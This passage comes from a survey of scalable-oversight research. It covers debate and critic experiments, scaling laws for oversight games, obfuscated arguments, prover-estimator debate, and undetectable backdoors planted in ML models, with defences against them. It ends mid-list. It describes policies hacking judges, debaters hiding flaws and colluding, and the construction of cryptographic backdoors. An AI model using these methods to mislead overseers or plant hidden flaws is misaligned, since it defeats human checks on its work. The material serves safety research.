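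A stronger critique can change the judge's score, but the judge may check little of it, as one programming problem shows. The task was to find the average number of steps a random walk takes to visit every point of a star-shaped network. The submitted program used a formula guessed from a single example. A weak critique tried a network with two arms of length one, calculated 6 steps, and noted that the formula also gave 6. A strong critique tried the same network, gave the answer as 4, and concluded that the formula was wrong. The judge scored the program 0.59 with the weak critique and zero with the strong one.

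The correct answer is 5, because the walk takes one step to reach the first tip, one step back and, on average, three more to reach the other tip. The formula is wrong, so the strong critique led the judge to the right verdict, but the critique's own calculation was also wrong. A careful reader could have recalculated the example in about a minute.

The two findings about fixed critics can both be right. Selection works on one problem at a time, so it can't discover a trick that works on every problem, such as impersonating the judge. Training can discover such a trick, and a critic that never changes may be unable to counter it. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges this limit and also says that its method can't detect small benefits from a better critic. A fixed critic may therefore be enough for light optimisation, but Arcadia Alignment's results give little reason to rely on one through a long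 training run.

### When a critique helps the judge

A critique can improve the judge's verdict only if the critic knows something the judge doesn't. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, measured when this happens, without training the models further. A strong model solved a problem, the same model acting as critic chose whether to agree with the solution, and a weaker model from the same company judged the solution.

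An update, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, added mathematics to the original tests of code and logic. The table gives the judge's macro-F1, an average of how well it identifies correct and incorrect solutions. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge that accepts everything scores badly however many solutions are correct.

| Task | Debater and judge | Solution only | Solution and critique | Full debate |
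|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.66 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
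| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.58 |

A single critique clearly helped the judge in four of the eight rows, and further rebuttals added almost nothing. Elasky and colleagues count five successes because their baseline is a judge who has read both the solution and the policy's defence of it. In the fifth case, gpt-oss on mathematics, that defence had misled the judge, and debate only restored the judge's performance to what it would have been after reading the solution alone.

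In all five original pairings, the debater was better at checking solutions than at producing them. It solved 60–74% of the problems and classified 76–91% of solutions correctly. But debate helped in only three pairings, the ones in which the critic classified solutions better than the unaided judge and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the cases reviewed, the gpt-oss judge did checking 67–82% of the time without a critic but 16–31% of the time with one, when it mostly summarised what it had read. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but they show that checking can be easier than producing, as the optimists assume, even when a critic doesn't help.

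Even the judges that benefited may have been trusting the critic more than checking it. On code, the stronger Qwen judge had a recall of 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when it was wrong. Some of that drop must come from the difficulty of the problems, since critics tend to be wrong about the hard ones. Elasky and colleagues still suspect that the judge often rubber-stamps the critic.

One commenter objected that a critic who is free to agree isn't an opponent, so the experiment tests a more elaborate grader rather than debate. The researchers accepted that their version isn't adversarial and said they wanted to train models on both adversarial and non-adversarial versions. The objection matters because a judge that does well by deferring to an honest critic would probably do badly against one rewarded for winning, which is much less safe to trust.

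### Oversight as the capability gap grows

A judge only slightly weaker than the policy may do well with a critic's help, but plans for supervising much stronger systems depend on what happens as the gap widens. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimates this by having language models play games in which a guard tries to oversee an opponent.

They used Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. Each model gets one rating as a guard, E_G, and another as an opponent, E_H, chosen so that the following formula fits the results as closely as possible:

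P(guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

The guard has a 50% chance of winning when the two ratings are equal, and about a 9% chance when it is rated 400 points below its opponent. The researchers then plotted these ratings against each model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots' answers. The slopes show how much an increase in general ability helps each side.

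| Game | The guard's task | Estimated success when the opponent's general rating is 400 points higher |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the true side after reading two debaters | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one secret killer among six players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Say whether a program contains a planted backdoor | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played crisis | 9.4% |

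Debate's 51.7% success rate is far higher than the rest but still amounts to almost no oversight, because a judge who flips a coin between two debaters is right half the time. More encouragingly, judges improved with general ability while debaters' ratings stayed flat, so stronger debaters weren't noticeably better at winning with false claims.

In the flawed-code game, the opponent alters a working program so that it still passes its tests but gives a wrong output on one chosen input. The guard reads the code and votes five times on whether it contains a backdoor. General ability helped the opponent more than the guard because stronger opponents wrote working backdoors more often. Among working backdoors, those written by stronger models were no harder to detect, and many would have been obvious to a person. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how well models in early 2025 could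 write a working backdoor than of how well they could hide one.

The percentages are also extrapolations. The models' general ratings spanned only 274 points, from 1103 to 1377, so no pair in the experiment was 400 points apart. Engels and colleagues extended the fitted lines and assumed that oversight could proceed in stages, with each trusted model overseeing a slightly stronger one, as in Leike's recursive plan. Every stage has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage.

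Their formulas show when stages help. Suppose each extra point of general rating adds one point to both the guard's and the opponent's rating in the game, and the opponent to be overseen is 400 points stronger in general. If guards have a 400-point advantage over opponents of equal general ability, a single stage succeeds 50% of the time, while two stages of 200 points succeed 76% of the time each, or 58% together. With no advantage, one stage succeeds 9% of the time and two stages only 6%. Building up oversight in stages therefore helps only if overseeing is easier than evading oversight when both sides are equally capable. The recursive plan already assumes a version of this, so the plan can't be used to support it.

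### Blind spots that critics and policies share

Two copies of the same model are evenly matched in a debate, as Irving and colleagues wanted, but they probably also miss some of the same flaws.

An opponent can be useful without being very reliable. In the earlier worked example of judge hacking, a hidden flaw spread because the judge accepted 90% of outputs that contained it and only 80% of correct ones. If a critic exposes the flaw in more than one in nine flawed outputs, without making the judge reject more correct ones, the acceptance rate for flawed outputs drops below 80% and training starts to remove them. This is a strong argument for debate. But if the critic never recognises the flaw, the acceptance rate stays at 90% and the flaw still spreads.

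Adding more critics or judges may not help either. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) models this by giving each error its own probability of passing a check. Suppose one check misses 20% of errors on average. If every error has the same 20% chance of passing, only about 3 in 10,000 survive five checks. If a fifth of the errors always pass and the rest never do, 20% still survive. A developer can't distinguish these cases from the average catch rate of a single check, because it is 80% in both. The paper also recommends measuring a checker on the policy's own errors, since a checker that is good at catching random errors may still miss the ones the policy tends to make.

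The evidence suggests that using a critic from another company somewhat reduces the risk of shared mistakes. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) reports that models from different families make less similar errors on average than models from the same family. For models of similar size, though, error similarity in the two groups overlaps substantially, so a critic from another company may still make the same mistakes. The problem may also get worse, since *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. It also found that AI judges give higher scores to models that resemble them.

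A judge can also miss errors without sharing a blind spot with the model it checks. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) points out that a strong model's remaining errors are subtle, so a weaker judge will miss more of them even if it fails in unrelated ways. The judge may also be lenient. *Verification Mirage*, a 2026 study of questions about medical images, describes a way to distinguish leniency from a shared weakness. It compares how often a model accepts its own wrong answers with how often it accepts those of other models, while hiding who wrote them.

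Nobody has yet run that comparison on a policy and critic trained by debate. DeepMind used the same model as policy and critic, with a judge from the same family. Elasky and colleagues also used critics and judges from the same family in all their tests. When a reader raised this, they replied that related models seemed more likely to share failures than to understand each other's arguments better, and that they planned to test critics from other families.

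### Beyond mathematics

All the debate training described here used questions with known answers. Researchers need those answers to detect judge hacking, but having them makes the problem easier in ways that may not carry over to questions without them. A judge can redo a disputed calculation but may have nothing comparable to check when the dispute is over whether an experiment was worth running. The DeepMind team expects persuasive but wrong arguments to be harder to recognise in disputes of that second kind.

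Mathematics also made the judge's task harder in one respect, because DeepMind's judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, and a solution with a faulty step can still reach the right answer. Even after finding a faulty step, the judge might have had to solve the problem itself. A good critique would be more useful to a judge who could reject a solution for any serious error. The experiment also provides little evidence about hidden flaws in reasoning, because a solution with bad reasoning and a correct answer counted as a success.

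When DeepMind trained a policy on a fifth of the problems, the policy's ability to win the judge's approval transferred to new problems more readily than its mathematical ability did. The researchers' explanation is that a judge's weaknesses are much the same from one problem to the next, while each problem needs its own mathematics. If that is right, training on a few fuzzy tasks where the judge can be exploited could teach a policy habits that it then uses everywhere.

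Debate also needs debaters that compete with each other. Two copies of a model already inclined to mislead the judge could cooperate, with the critic ignoring the flaws that matter. The companion post acknowledges this risk and proposes debate for models that aren't yet so misaligned, to keep supervision mistakes from making them more misaligned. DeepMind instructed some policies to give wrong answers, and training brought their accuracy back to about the usual peak, with or without a critic. The team calls this a relatively mild test, since an instruction is probably easier to override than a habit learned in training.

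For fuzzy tasks, the team suggests training a smaller policy and judge and using a more powerful model as a stand-in for the ground truth. That would make experiments possible, but one of Liu and colleagues' policies learned a trick that also fooled such a stand-in. Experts would also have to check some outputs, and they might disagree on the hardest fuzzy tasks.

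## Long arguments whose flaw nobody can locate

A critic helps the judge by pointing to a flaw the judge can confirm, but this works only if the critic knows where the flaw is. An *obfuscated argument* is a long argument for a false conclusion whose faulty step neither side can locate. The critic can be sure the conclusion is false and still have nothing specific to show the judge. Barnes and Christiano described the problem in *Debate update* (2020), after running debates between people.

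### Debates about physics

The debates were about physics problems involving icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. One debater argued for the correct answer and the other for a wrong one. The judges were contractors who had passed a reasoning test but got at least one easier physics question wrong, so the problems were probably too hard for them to solve alone.

At first, dishonest debaters succeeded by being evasive and wording their claims ambiguously, so the researchers made the rules stricter. Debaters had to support each answer with answers to smaller questions, then do the same for one of those answers, until they reached a single question narrow enough for the judge to decide. They could also cross-examine an opponent's teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate, which made it harder for the opponent to change the meaning of a claim halfway through.

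The new rules dealt with those tricks but not with obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater builds one by picking a supporting claim that would probably be true if the wrong answer were right, and has about an even chance of being true anyway. The claim must sound like something an honest debater would say, and be substantial enough to support the wrong answer if the judge accepts it. The debater then defends this claim with more claims of the same kind. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, this was possible for every physics problem they had been studying.

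Honest arguments looked much the same. Two of them had about 30 claims each when less than half of the argument was written out. At the end of one, the debaters disagreed most over whether a claim was about 100% or 96% likely, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater. Whichever side is lying, the judge sees a long argument that one debater considers sound and the other considers flawed somewhere. Any step the judge checks will be correct if the argument is honest and will almost always be correct if it is dishonest.

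This evidence is suggestive but thin. Barnes and Christiano present examples but no success rate. When a reader asked whether other experts had searched the transcripts for the flaws, the answer was "Not systematically." A third physicist might have found what the two debaters missed. But according to the same reply, people may not be naturally good at this strategy, so a trained model might do it better.

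### A false claim in 1,024 pieces

Barnes and Christiano also give an example in formal logic, which shows exactly where the error goes. Suppose a dishonest debater wants to defend a false claim F. The debater picks a statement A that neither side can settle and that has a 50% chance of being true, then argues:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

Together these imply F, and exactly one of them is false. If A is false, it is the first; otherwise it is the second, because the second leads from a true statement to a false one.

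The debater can now split each of these claims again. To defend any claim X, the debater picks a new unsettled statement B and argues "if B, then X" and "if 'if B, then X' is true, then X is true". When X is true, both of these are true. When X is false, the first is false if B is true, and the second is false if B is false. (Logicians count "if B, then X" as true whenever B is false.) Each split therefore passes the error on to just one of the two new claims. With B used to split claim 1 and another statement, C, used to split claim 2, there are four pieces, each with a 25% chance of being the false one:

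| A | B or C | The false piece |
|---|---|---|
| False | B is true | If B, then A |
| False | B is false | If "if B, then A", then A |
| True | C is true | If C, then claim 2 |
| True | C is false | If "if C, then claim 2", then claim 2 |

Ten levels of splitting in two give 1,024 pieces, only one of which is false. A judge who checks 50 at random has about a 4.9% chance (50/1,024) of finding it. Suppose the judge knows that the argument is either completely sound or has one false piece like this, and at first considers both equally likely. After 50 checks that find nothing wrong, the judge should be only about 51% confident that the argument is sound.

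A critic doesn't help if it can't tell whether the statements are true either. It can honestly say only that something is wrong and that each piece has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being the flawed one. A dishonest critic can say the same about a sound argument. The critic could go through all 1,024 pieces if it could check them one at a time, but each extra level doubles the number of pieces, and 40 levels give more than a trillion.

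The trick fails against anyone who can work out whether the right ten statements are true. Knowing whether A is true shows which half contains the false piece, the next statement shows which quarter, and so on. The dishonest debater therefore has to choose, at nearly every level, a question the opponent can't answer.

### What debaters with limited computation can establish

Debate's guarantee for problems in PSPACE assumes perfect debaters. Cross-examination extends the guarantee to NEXP, a larger class where the supporting argument can be exponentially long. This raised hopes that an argument's length wouldn't matter as long as a person could understand each step, because the debaters would take the judge directly to the disputed step.

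Barnes and Christiano concluded that this hope was too optimistic, because a real debater, unlike a perfect one, can't find the one false piece among a trillion. Greater intelligence probably won't remove the obstacle either. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that even a superhuman system probably won't solve the worst cases of NP-hard problems, which are at least as hard as anything in NP, let alone those of PSPACE-hard problems.

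Barnes and Christiano think that if the debaters have only polynomial time, debate can support only conclusions in a complexity class called MA. MA is like NP, except that the checker may use random numbers and has a limited chance of error. Debate would then establish only what the debaters could verify themselves. It would still save people much effort, since the debaters would do most of the checking, but the argument would have to be small enough for the models to search during training. The comparison with MA is an analogy, and nobody has proved that language models have exactly this limit.

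The limit matters because people often know things that they can't prove step by step. An engineer who has seen many similar designs might be justifiably 90% confident that a new one will fail, but be unable to write an argument that a layperson could check in full. A model that has learned from far more examples may have much more knowledge of this kind. When it has to justify a conclusion to a layperson, the argument may be very long and have little to do with how the model reached the conclusion, so the model may be bad at finding errors in it.

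### Rejecting work without evidence

Leike's reply, in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, is to reject work that lacks evidence. He imagines a model writing a program that relies on a certain number being prime, when the model has only a kind of intuition that it is. The critic points out that there is no evidence, and the judge rejects the program, whether the intuition was right or the model was trying to sneak in a bug.

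This policy imposes an *alignment tax*, the performance or money that developers give up to keep a system safe or checkable. They might have to run slower code or do the task themselves, even though the model had the right answer. Leike thinks automated alignment research could bear a fairly large tax, because the system doing it doesn't have to compete in a market with less careful rivals.

Leike also responds to Barnes and Christiano's example about RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. The honest debater uses a quick test to show that the number isn't prime without revealing its factors. The dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. At least one of those claims is false, but proving which would mean finding a factor. Leike replies that people can learn how the test works and accept its result. Barnes and Christiano themselves didn't expect this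 example to cause trouble, since a judge could see that factoring is much harder than running the test. They saw no similar clue in the physics debates.

Leike's rule works well when evidence is missing, but an obfuscated argument seems to have plenty, since nearly all of its thousand steps check out. To be safe, the judge would have to reject every long argument that a single undetected error could ruin, including the sound ones. This policy is still workable, but it could make the AI much less useful.

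Leike wasn't sure how much the problem matters in practice, because measurements of the discriminator–critique gap hadn't clearly shown it. But researchers measured that gap on short tasks such as summaries, which leave little room for an obfuscated argument. Leike acknowledged that larger models or harder tasks might reveal the problem.

### Writing out the whole argument

*Doubly-efficient debate*, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2023, prevents obfuscation by making a debater write everything out. The simplest version has three steps:

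1. One debater writes out the complete argument, in steps that a person could judge.
2. The opponent names a step that it considers wrong.
3. A person checks only that step. If it is correct, the first debater wins, and otherwise the opponent wins.

The debate is efficient in two ways, for the debaters and for the judge. The honest debater needs only slightly more computation than carrying out the argument takes, even against a liar with unlimited computation. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument gets. Of the 1,024 pieces, the opponent would check all and a person would check one.

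Brown-Cohen and colleagues also cover questions that people disagree about. In their example, a debater reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn and has to exclude studies with clear flaws in their methods. For one study, the debater predicts that three-quarters of people would see a clear flaw. If the opponent disputes this, raters judge that study, and the debater wins if the share who see a clear flaw is close enough to three-quarters.

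Small errors in such predictions can add up over a long argument. The number of human judgements therefore grows with K², where K measures how strongly these errors affect the final answer. The method saves work only if K is well below the square root of the number of steps. For an argument of 10,000 steps, K has to be well below 100.

The larger limitation of doubly-efficient debate is that the models have to produce the whole argument. Suppose a model solves a problem in 1,000 steps, and justifying each step to a person takes another 1,000. The complete argument has a million steps. If the model wrote out only its own 1,000 steps and expanded one that its opponent disputed, the total would be 2,000. But the opponent would have to identify the wrong step, and a dishonest debater can construct the argument so that the opponent can't. Doubly-efficient debate avoids these obfuscated arguments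 by requiring the complete argument.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explores a way to get the shortcut back by testing whether a debater can answer the kind of question it claims to have answered. In a dispute about prime factors, the opponent could multiply two primes of its own choosing and ask a fresh copy of the debater about their product. The opponent knows the correct answer, so it can expose a bluff. But for some problems it is too hard to make up realistic test questions with known answers. A reader also objected that the fresh copy could just say "I don't know." The researchers conceded that this should count against the debater only if the test question and the original are about equally hard, and that they didn't know how to make that condition precise.

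### Making the prover find the mistake

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps the shortcut but changes who has to find the mistake. One model, the *prover*, defends an answer, and the other, the *estimator*, only has to estimate how likely the prover's claims are to be true.

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question. The estimator gives its own probability for the answer, and the prover gets a small initial reward that is larger when the estimator agrees with it.
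2. The prover breaks its claim into a few subclaims, and the estimator gives probabilities for those.
3. The prover says whether the estimator's earlier probability for the whole claim was too high, too low or about right. It gains if the new probabilities imply an error in that direction, and loses if they imply the opposite.
4. The prover picks a subclaim, and the two models repeat steps 2 and 3 on it.
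5. At the last level, a person judges a single claim. The prover gains or loses according to how far off the estimator's probability was, and whether the prover predicted the direction of the error.

The estimator's reward is always the opposite of the prover's. Suppose the prover breaks a false claim into ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither model knows which. The estimator can say that exactly one is false and give each a 90% chance of being true. If the prover picks one and says that 90% is too low, it will be right nine times out of ten, for a gain of 0.1 each time. The tenth time it loses 0.9. Leaving aside how the protocol scales rewards from round to round, its average gain is

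0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

So the prover gains nothing by hiding the error from both of them. In ordinary recursive debate, the estimator would have to find the false subclaim, but here it only has to report its uncertainty accurately.

The main theorem extends this to any strategy the prover might use. Let d be the number of rounds after the first answer, and let ρ measure how sensitive the prover's argument is to small errors. On almost every question, an honest prover that knows the answers to all its subclaims can secure an average reward of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, whatever the estimator does. For any prover, honest or not, some estimator can hold its average reward down to

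(share of questions the prover answers correctly) / ρᵈ⁺¹ + η.

The estimator can make η arbitrarily small by using more computation. If η is small enough, a prover that often lies earns less than one that tells the truth, so answering truthfully is the prover's best strategy, provided the estimator always responds well.

The estimator needs only a moderate multiple of the prover's computation if each claim has few subclaims. But the bound includes a factor of 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims per round, and this factor is about a billion when q is 10. More importantly, the proof shows that a good estimator exists but gives no practical way to obtain one, because its construction uses the true answers, which would take exponential computation to work out.

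### Arguments that survive small errors

The prover can't always win with a correct argument. Suppose its argument has 1,000 steps, all true and all necessary. A dishonest estimator can insist that exactly one step is wrong and give each step a 99.9% chance of being true. Whichever step the prover picks, the estimator is off by only 0.1 percentage points, so the prover gains very little. An honest estimator should give the same probabilities if one unknown step really were wrong.

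Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require *stability*. If each subclaim's answer changes with a probability of at most ε, a stable argument must satisfy

P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρ × ε.

The paper's example is the claim that most studies of a drug find it effective. If two-thirds do, a quarter of those would have to be wrong for the majority to disappear. Here ρ is 4, so a 1% chance of error in each study gives at most a 4% chance of error in the conclusion. ρ is 10 if a conclusion needs all ten of its subclaims to be true, and 2 if it fails only when at least five are false.

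Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that, with d rounds per debate, training under the new protocol needs on the order of ρᵈ debates to get a useful signal, compared with qᵈ if the opponent picks at random from q subclaims each round. With ten subclaims per round and three rounds, random choice would take about 1,000 debates, while the new protocol would take about eight for a stable argument with ρ = 2. But for a sound argument shaped like the logic example, in which every claim depends on both of its parts, ρ and q are both 2, so ten rounds would take about 1,024 debates by either method.

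Stability affects only the protocol's usefulness. If the prover can't find a stable argument, the protocol rejects even a correct one, but the limit on a dishonest prover's reward still holds. An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem because of how it defined stability, which the July 2026 version corrects. A follow-up, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), proves that sensitivity to errors determines exactly which problems debate can settle efficiently, among protocols that break claims down in this way and treat human judgement as a black box. The stability requirement therefore isn't just a weakness of the original proof.

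Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) find a similar limit with a different method in *How to Avoid Debate*. They drop the second model, partly because debate assumes that the two models are equally able and that one is truthful. Instead, a single model proves to the judge that it carried out a long computation correctly, and the judge spot-checks a few of the human judgements the computation relied on. This works if a small share of wrong judgements would not change the result. For example, if a false conclusion requires at least 10% of the judgements to be wrong, 50 random checks will find a wrong one about 99.5% of the time, compared with 4.9% when only one piece in 1,024 is false.

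Chen and colleagues suggest making more tasks robust through redundancy, for example by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. That protects against careless raters, but an argument that depends on every step remains vulnerable. If five people judge each of 1,000 steps, three wrong answers on the same step, out of 5,000 answers in total, are enough to overturn the conclusion.

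### How much prover–estimator debate settles

When Brown-Cohen and Irving presented the protocol from *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) to other alignment researchers, Barnes praised the mathematics but didn't think it should change people's views much on whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. Barnes thought the protocol didn't solve the examples in the 2020 post and that the phrase "avoiding obfuscation" in the paper's title was a bit misleading.

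Jacob Pfau, another researcher, asked why. The protocol shows that obfuscation threatens only completeness, meaning that an honest prover may get no credit for a correct answer. Pfau expected this to be news to most people who knew about the problem. Barnes replied that it had always been a completeness problem. The 2020 post was about how to tell honest arguments from obfuscated ones, and nothing in it contradicted the point that a judge could stay safe by ignoring anything that might be obfuscated.

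Barnes is right that the original problem remains for arguments that need every step. But the protocol is better than rejecting all long arguments, because it can reward those that survive small errors without anyone finding the flaws in the rest. How much this helps depends on how many important conclusions have arguments that tolerate small errors, and neither side has good evidence about that. Barnes thought it plausible that the honest debaters in the physics experiments could have done better by using more independent lines of evidence. Barnes also mentioned a likely exception, which is translation by a model that learned without seeing matched texts. Such a model might translate a sentence correctly but have no compact argument for its translation.

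Brown-Cohen and Irving also see independent evidence as the main way to achieve stability, but someone then has to judge whether the evidence is independent. Irving agreed with Barnes that the question needs experiments, and thought the ones since 2020 had been too weak to detect the problem. Pfau suggested asking debaters whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, with only the debaters able to see the proof. The correct answer is known, but to convince the judge, the debaters would have to argue about what makes a proof natural, and it isn't obvious what would count as independent evidence for that.

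A commenter raised a different worry that matters more for planted flaws, asking what happens if the prover knows where the flaw is and the estimator doesn't. In the earlier example with ten subclaims, the prover could pick a true one every time and say that the estimator's 90% was too low. It would always gain 0.1, instead of gaining nothing on average.

Irving replied that the theory assumes two similar models, and that letting the estimator see the prover's reasoning or context should stop the prover from hiding things. He said the guarantee doesn't hold if the prover is stronger or very different. This conflicts with the usual advice to choose a critic from another company so that it shares fewer of the policy's blind spots.

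The guarantee also depends on the person who makes the final judgement. Another commenter pointed out that a prover could steer the debate towards claims that people consistently misjudge. Irving called this a big issue. He said that protocols might be able to guard against some kinds of systematic error, but he did not say that this one does.

### Training a prover and an estimator

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to use the protocol to train models to answer multiple-choice questions about passages of several thousand words. The prover and the estimator both started as a Llama model with one billion parameters, very small by current standards, and larger AI models replaced the human judge. They trained the estimator to match the judge's verdicts and updated it five times as often as the prover, so that it could keep up with the prover's strategy.

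The models didn't reach the equilibrium that the theory predicts. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%. The prover's behaviour hardly changed, and its average reward was mostly negative. Models with three and eight billion parameters didn't learn reliably either. In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator gave nearly all of them a probability close to 50%.

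Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what models can learn in training, and they describe the failure as structural rather than a matter of scale. Their experiment can't establish that because, by their own account, the models were small, the debates were shallow and the judge's verdicts were noisy. A prover that can't break a claim into relevant parts barely tests the protocol's incentives. They also say that the results don't refute the theory and that they never tested obfuscated arguments directly.

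The mismatch could still be real, because the theorem establishes only that a good estimator exists, which gives little reason to expect ordinary training to find it. Guan and Hou recommend getting reliable verdicts, relevant subclaims and an estimator with sensible probabilities before testing the protocol on long arguments with hidden flaws.

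## Flaws planted in code and trained models

Neither side in an obfuscated argument knows where the flaw is, but someone who plants a flaw in a program or a trained model does. For some kinds of model, cryptography can guarantee that nobody else will find the planted flaw. This guarantee is the most rigorous result sceptics have, although it covers less than its reputation suggests.

### What "undetectable" means

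Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays an outside firm to train a model that approves or rejects loan applications. The bank can check the model's accuracy on applications it has kept back. But the firm may have planted a backdoor that lets it turn any rejection into an approval by slightly changing the application, such as the last digits of the amount requested. The firm could sell this service to applicants.

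Suppose the model gives each input x one of two labels, +1 or −1. Honest training produces a model h. The dishonest firm produces a model h̃ and a secret key, which lets it turn any x into a very similar input x′ with

h̃(x′) = −h̃(x).

The backdoor is undetectable if no checker with a realistic (polynomial) amount of computing time can tell the two models apart noticeably better than by guessing:

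P(checker objects to h̃) − P(checker objects to h) ≈ 0.

How much the theorem covers depends on what the checker may inspect. If the checker can only run the model and look at its answers (*black-box* access), the firm can plant a backdoor in any classifier, and the checker can't find even one input on which the tampered model and the original disagree. The proof assumes only that some functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse, an assumption most of cryptography shares. Someone who read the model's code might still notice an extra mechanism.

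With *white-box* access, the checker sees everything, including the model's weights, the training data and the random numbers used in training. The guarantee covers two simple kinds of network with a single hidden layer. It assumes that certain well-studied problems are hard, either problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) or finding a cluster hidden in a random network. The firm can follow the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tamper only with the random numbers, as in Leike's hypothetical example. For these networks, even a reviewer who knows this trick well can't tell from the finished model whether the firm used it.

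Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, prove that for a class of deep networks, even a checker with unlimited computing power can detect a backdoor only slightly better than by guessing. This is because honest networks of this type have the same weak points, which are pairs of different inputs that the network treats as almost identical. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody can find such a pair efficiently, but the dishonest trainer knows one in advance. The difference between an honest and a backdoored network is therefore almost entirely in what the trainer knows.

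The same paper reports that someone without the key to the 2022 work's lattice-based backdoor can efficiently find misleading inputs that work better than the key holder's. The backdoor is still undetectable, but it gives the key holder no special power.

All these white-box results concern networks whose first layer consists of random numbers that training doesn't change, and language models aren't built that way. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that a later extension to arbitrary networks and language models relies on a form of program scrambling that remains impractical. So the theorems rule out an inspection method that works on every model, but they don't establish how well inspection could work on the models people use.

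### Why the secret matters

Planting one of these backdoors takes little more effort than honest training, because the firm only has to draw its random numbers differently. Finding the backdoor would mean solving a problem that cryptographers assume is infeasible, but confirming it is trivial once someone reveals the key. In Bogdanov and colleagues' version, the checker runs the model on two inputs and compares the results.

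Christiano's claim that reported flaws are usually easy to confirm therefore holds here but doesn't help, because a critic without the key has no flaw to report. A more capable critic wouldn't find one either unless it could break the cryptography. A critic's best hope is to see the producer's private reasoning or files, as Irving suggested for debate, and find the key there.

### Redoing the work

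Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer supply the random numbers instead of the producer, or that several servers generate them jointly, which is safe if at least one server is honest. The producer would then prove that it had run the agreed procedure with those numbers. Such a proof takes considerably more computation than the training itself. It also helps only customers who know which procedure to ask for, so it would not help a bank that hired the firm for its expertise, or a laboratory that asked an AI system to design a training method.

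A customer with enough computing power could skip the proof and rerun the training with its own random numbers. That removes a backdoor that depends on the random numbers, but any other flaw in the training code stays. Training the finished model a little further is less reliable. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a producer can convert any network into one that gives the same answers and doesn't change at all under the standard training method. (A network that refused to learn anything would, however, make most customers suspicious.)

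In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike says that rewriting code could be easier than finding a flaw hidden in it. This is a large concession to the sceptic, because the easiest safe check would then be to do the task again, and supervisors who can't do the task don't have that option.

The concession is smaller when the hard part of the work was coming up with the idea. A programmer who reads someone else's fast algorithm can often write their own version even if they couldn't have invented it, and a weaker but trusted model might do the same. But rewriting removes only flaws in the details, because a faithful rewrite will copy any flaw in the design.

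### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes defences that remove a backdoor, if there is one, without detecting it. It compares this to washing your hands without first checking for germs.

Suppose the right answer is a linear function of the input, so it changes at a constant rate along any straight line. Suppose also that the model is accurate on nearly all ordinary inputs. The defender wants an answer for an input x that an attacker may have chosen.

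1. The defender picks two random inputs that lie on a straight line with x. The method makes each of them, taken alone, look like an ordinary random input.
2. The defender asks the model about those two inputs, and never about x.
3. The defender extends the line through the two answers to estimate the answer for x.
4. The defender repeats this several times and takes the median.

The method never uses the model's answers for x or for inputs near it, which the attacker may have corrupted. However, it loses precision. In the basic version, with n input variables, the model has to be 20n times as accurate on ordinary inputs as the final answer needs to be. With 100 variables, an answer that may be off by £2,000 requires a model that is nearly always within £1.

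A few random samples are enough to check the model's ordinary accuracy, so the defender doesn't have to trust it. However, the defender must know something about the pattern the right answers follow. The 2024 proofs cover tasks where the right answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial or one of a family of simple logical rules that includes shallow decision trees. Nobody knows of a comparable rule for good research or secure software. The defence must also use fewer resources than training a clean model from scratch, because anyone with enough data and computing power can do that instead.

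The 2022 paper analyses an older defence that averages the model's answers over many slightly altered copies of the input. This works if the alterations are larger than the change that triggers the backdoor. An attacker who knows the size of the alterations can prepare a backdoor that needs a larger change.

### Catching the trigger when someone uses it

A defender can check whether the current input triggers a backdoor instead of checking whether the model contains one. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study this as a game in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*.

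1. The attacker chooses a model.
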